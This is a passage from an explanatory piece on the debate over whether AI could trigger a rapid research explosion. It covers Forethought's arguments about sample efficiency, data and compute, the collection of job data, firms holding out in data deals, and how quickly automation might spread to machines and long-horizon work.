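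A reader of Forethought objects that researchers have to keep updating their taste as the field moves, from a small number of recent results. An AI that needs many examples to learn would fall further behind the faster the field moved. The reader therefore suspects that an explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. The objection is serious because Forethought itself expects AI to reach parity while its sample efficiency is still weak. Forethought answers that companies have several ways to improve sample efficiency, and that the bottleneck disappears once AI can master methods missing from the human data.

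Forethought also considers the possibility that data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human ceiling. In that case, the growing difficulty would already have slowed past progress. Beyond the ceiling, the difficulty would stop growing, so progress could accelerate more than the past trend implies. Forethought thinks this is less likely than a single slowdown at the ceiling. Overall, it would be surprised if missing data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

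Forethought is less confident about computing power. Some new methods help only when models train with more compute and more data. If progress would be half as fast without that growth, r would also halve, and the published estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95. Software alone could not drive an explosion at any value in that range. Forethought accepts that this could happen but attributes it to a shortage of compute, so its conclusion about data can be right even if no explosion occurs.

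### From AI research to other work

After a narrow explosion, AI would still have to learn thousands of other jobs. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job within four months. If AI learned as efficiently as a person, that would be plenty for most routine work.

The recordings would be less useful for long projects. However many people took part, no one would be recorded for more than four months, so the data wouldn't show how a decision turned out five years later. Old records could fill some of this gap, but Reed complains that they usually leave out the steps. Forethought concedes that skills specific to one position would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to follow the single person who holds it.

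Companies might also refuse to share their data, since an AI that learned from it could help their competitors. Forethought gives an example with three firms that each earn $1 a year making bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls the missing ingredient and can take $4 for supplying it. An equal split of the $9 would give each firm only $3, so each would do better by holding out, and the deal may collapse even though everyone could gain. Forethought thinks companies could avoid this through exclusive deals, in which each gets an AI that is trained on its own data and works only for that company. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the narrow explosion.

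Reed could accept much of this plan and still say it supports his view, because it relies on gathering data from the real economy. He makes the same point about AI companies that might build their own factories or businesses to get data, which he expects to be slow and expensive. On this point, the two sides disagree mainly about timing. According to Transformer, one side expects a gap of months after the narrow explosion, while the other expects perhaps five years, 20 years or longer.

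Greenblatt doubts that AI would have to master every job before it could transform the economy. It could do so if it were excellent at designing chips, factories and robots, even if it were poor at politics. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns but no idea how to behave in Parliament. Patel had long been sceptical of a rapid explosion, but he wrote after the debate that Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that the speed-up was plausible.

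Chips and robots are well outside AI research, however, and engineers have to build them to find out whether they work. Reed doubts that an AI could design a better military drone without getting advice from soldiers and watching its first prototypes crash. An AI could need far fewer prototypes than people do, but each would still take time to build and test. A narrow explosion could therefore spread quickly to other software, more slowly to machines, and most slowly to work whose results take years to appear.
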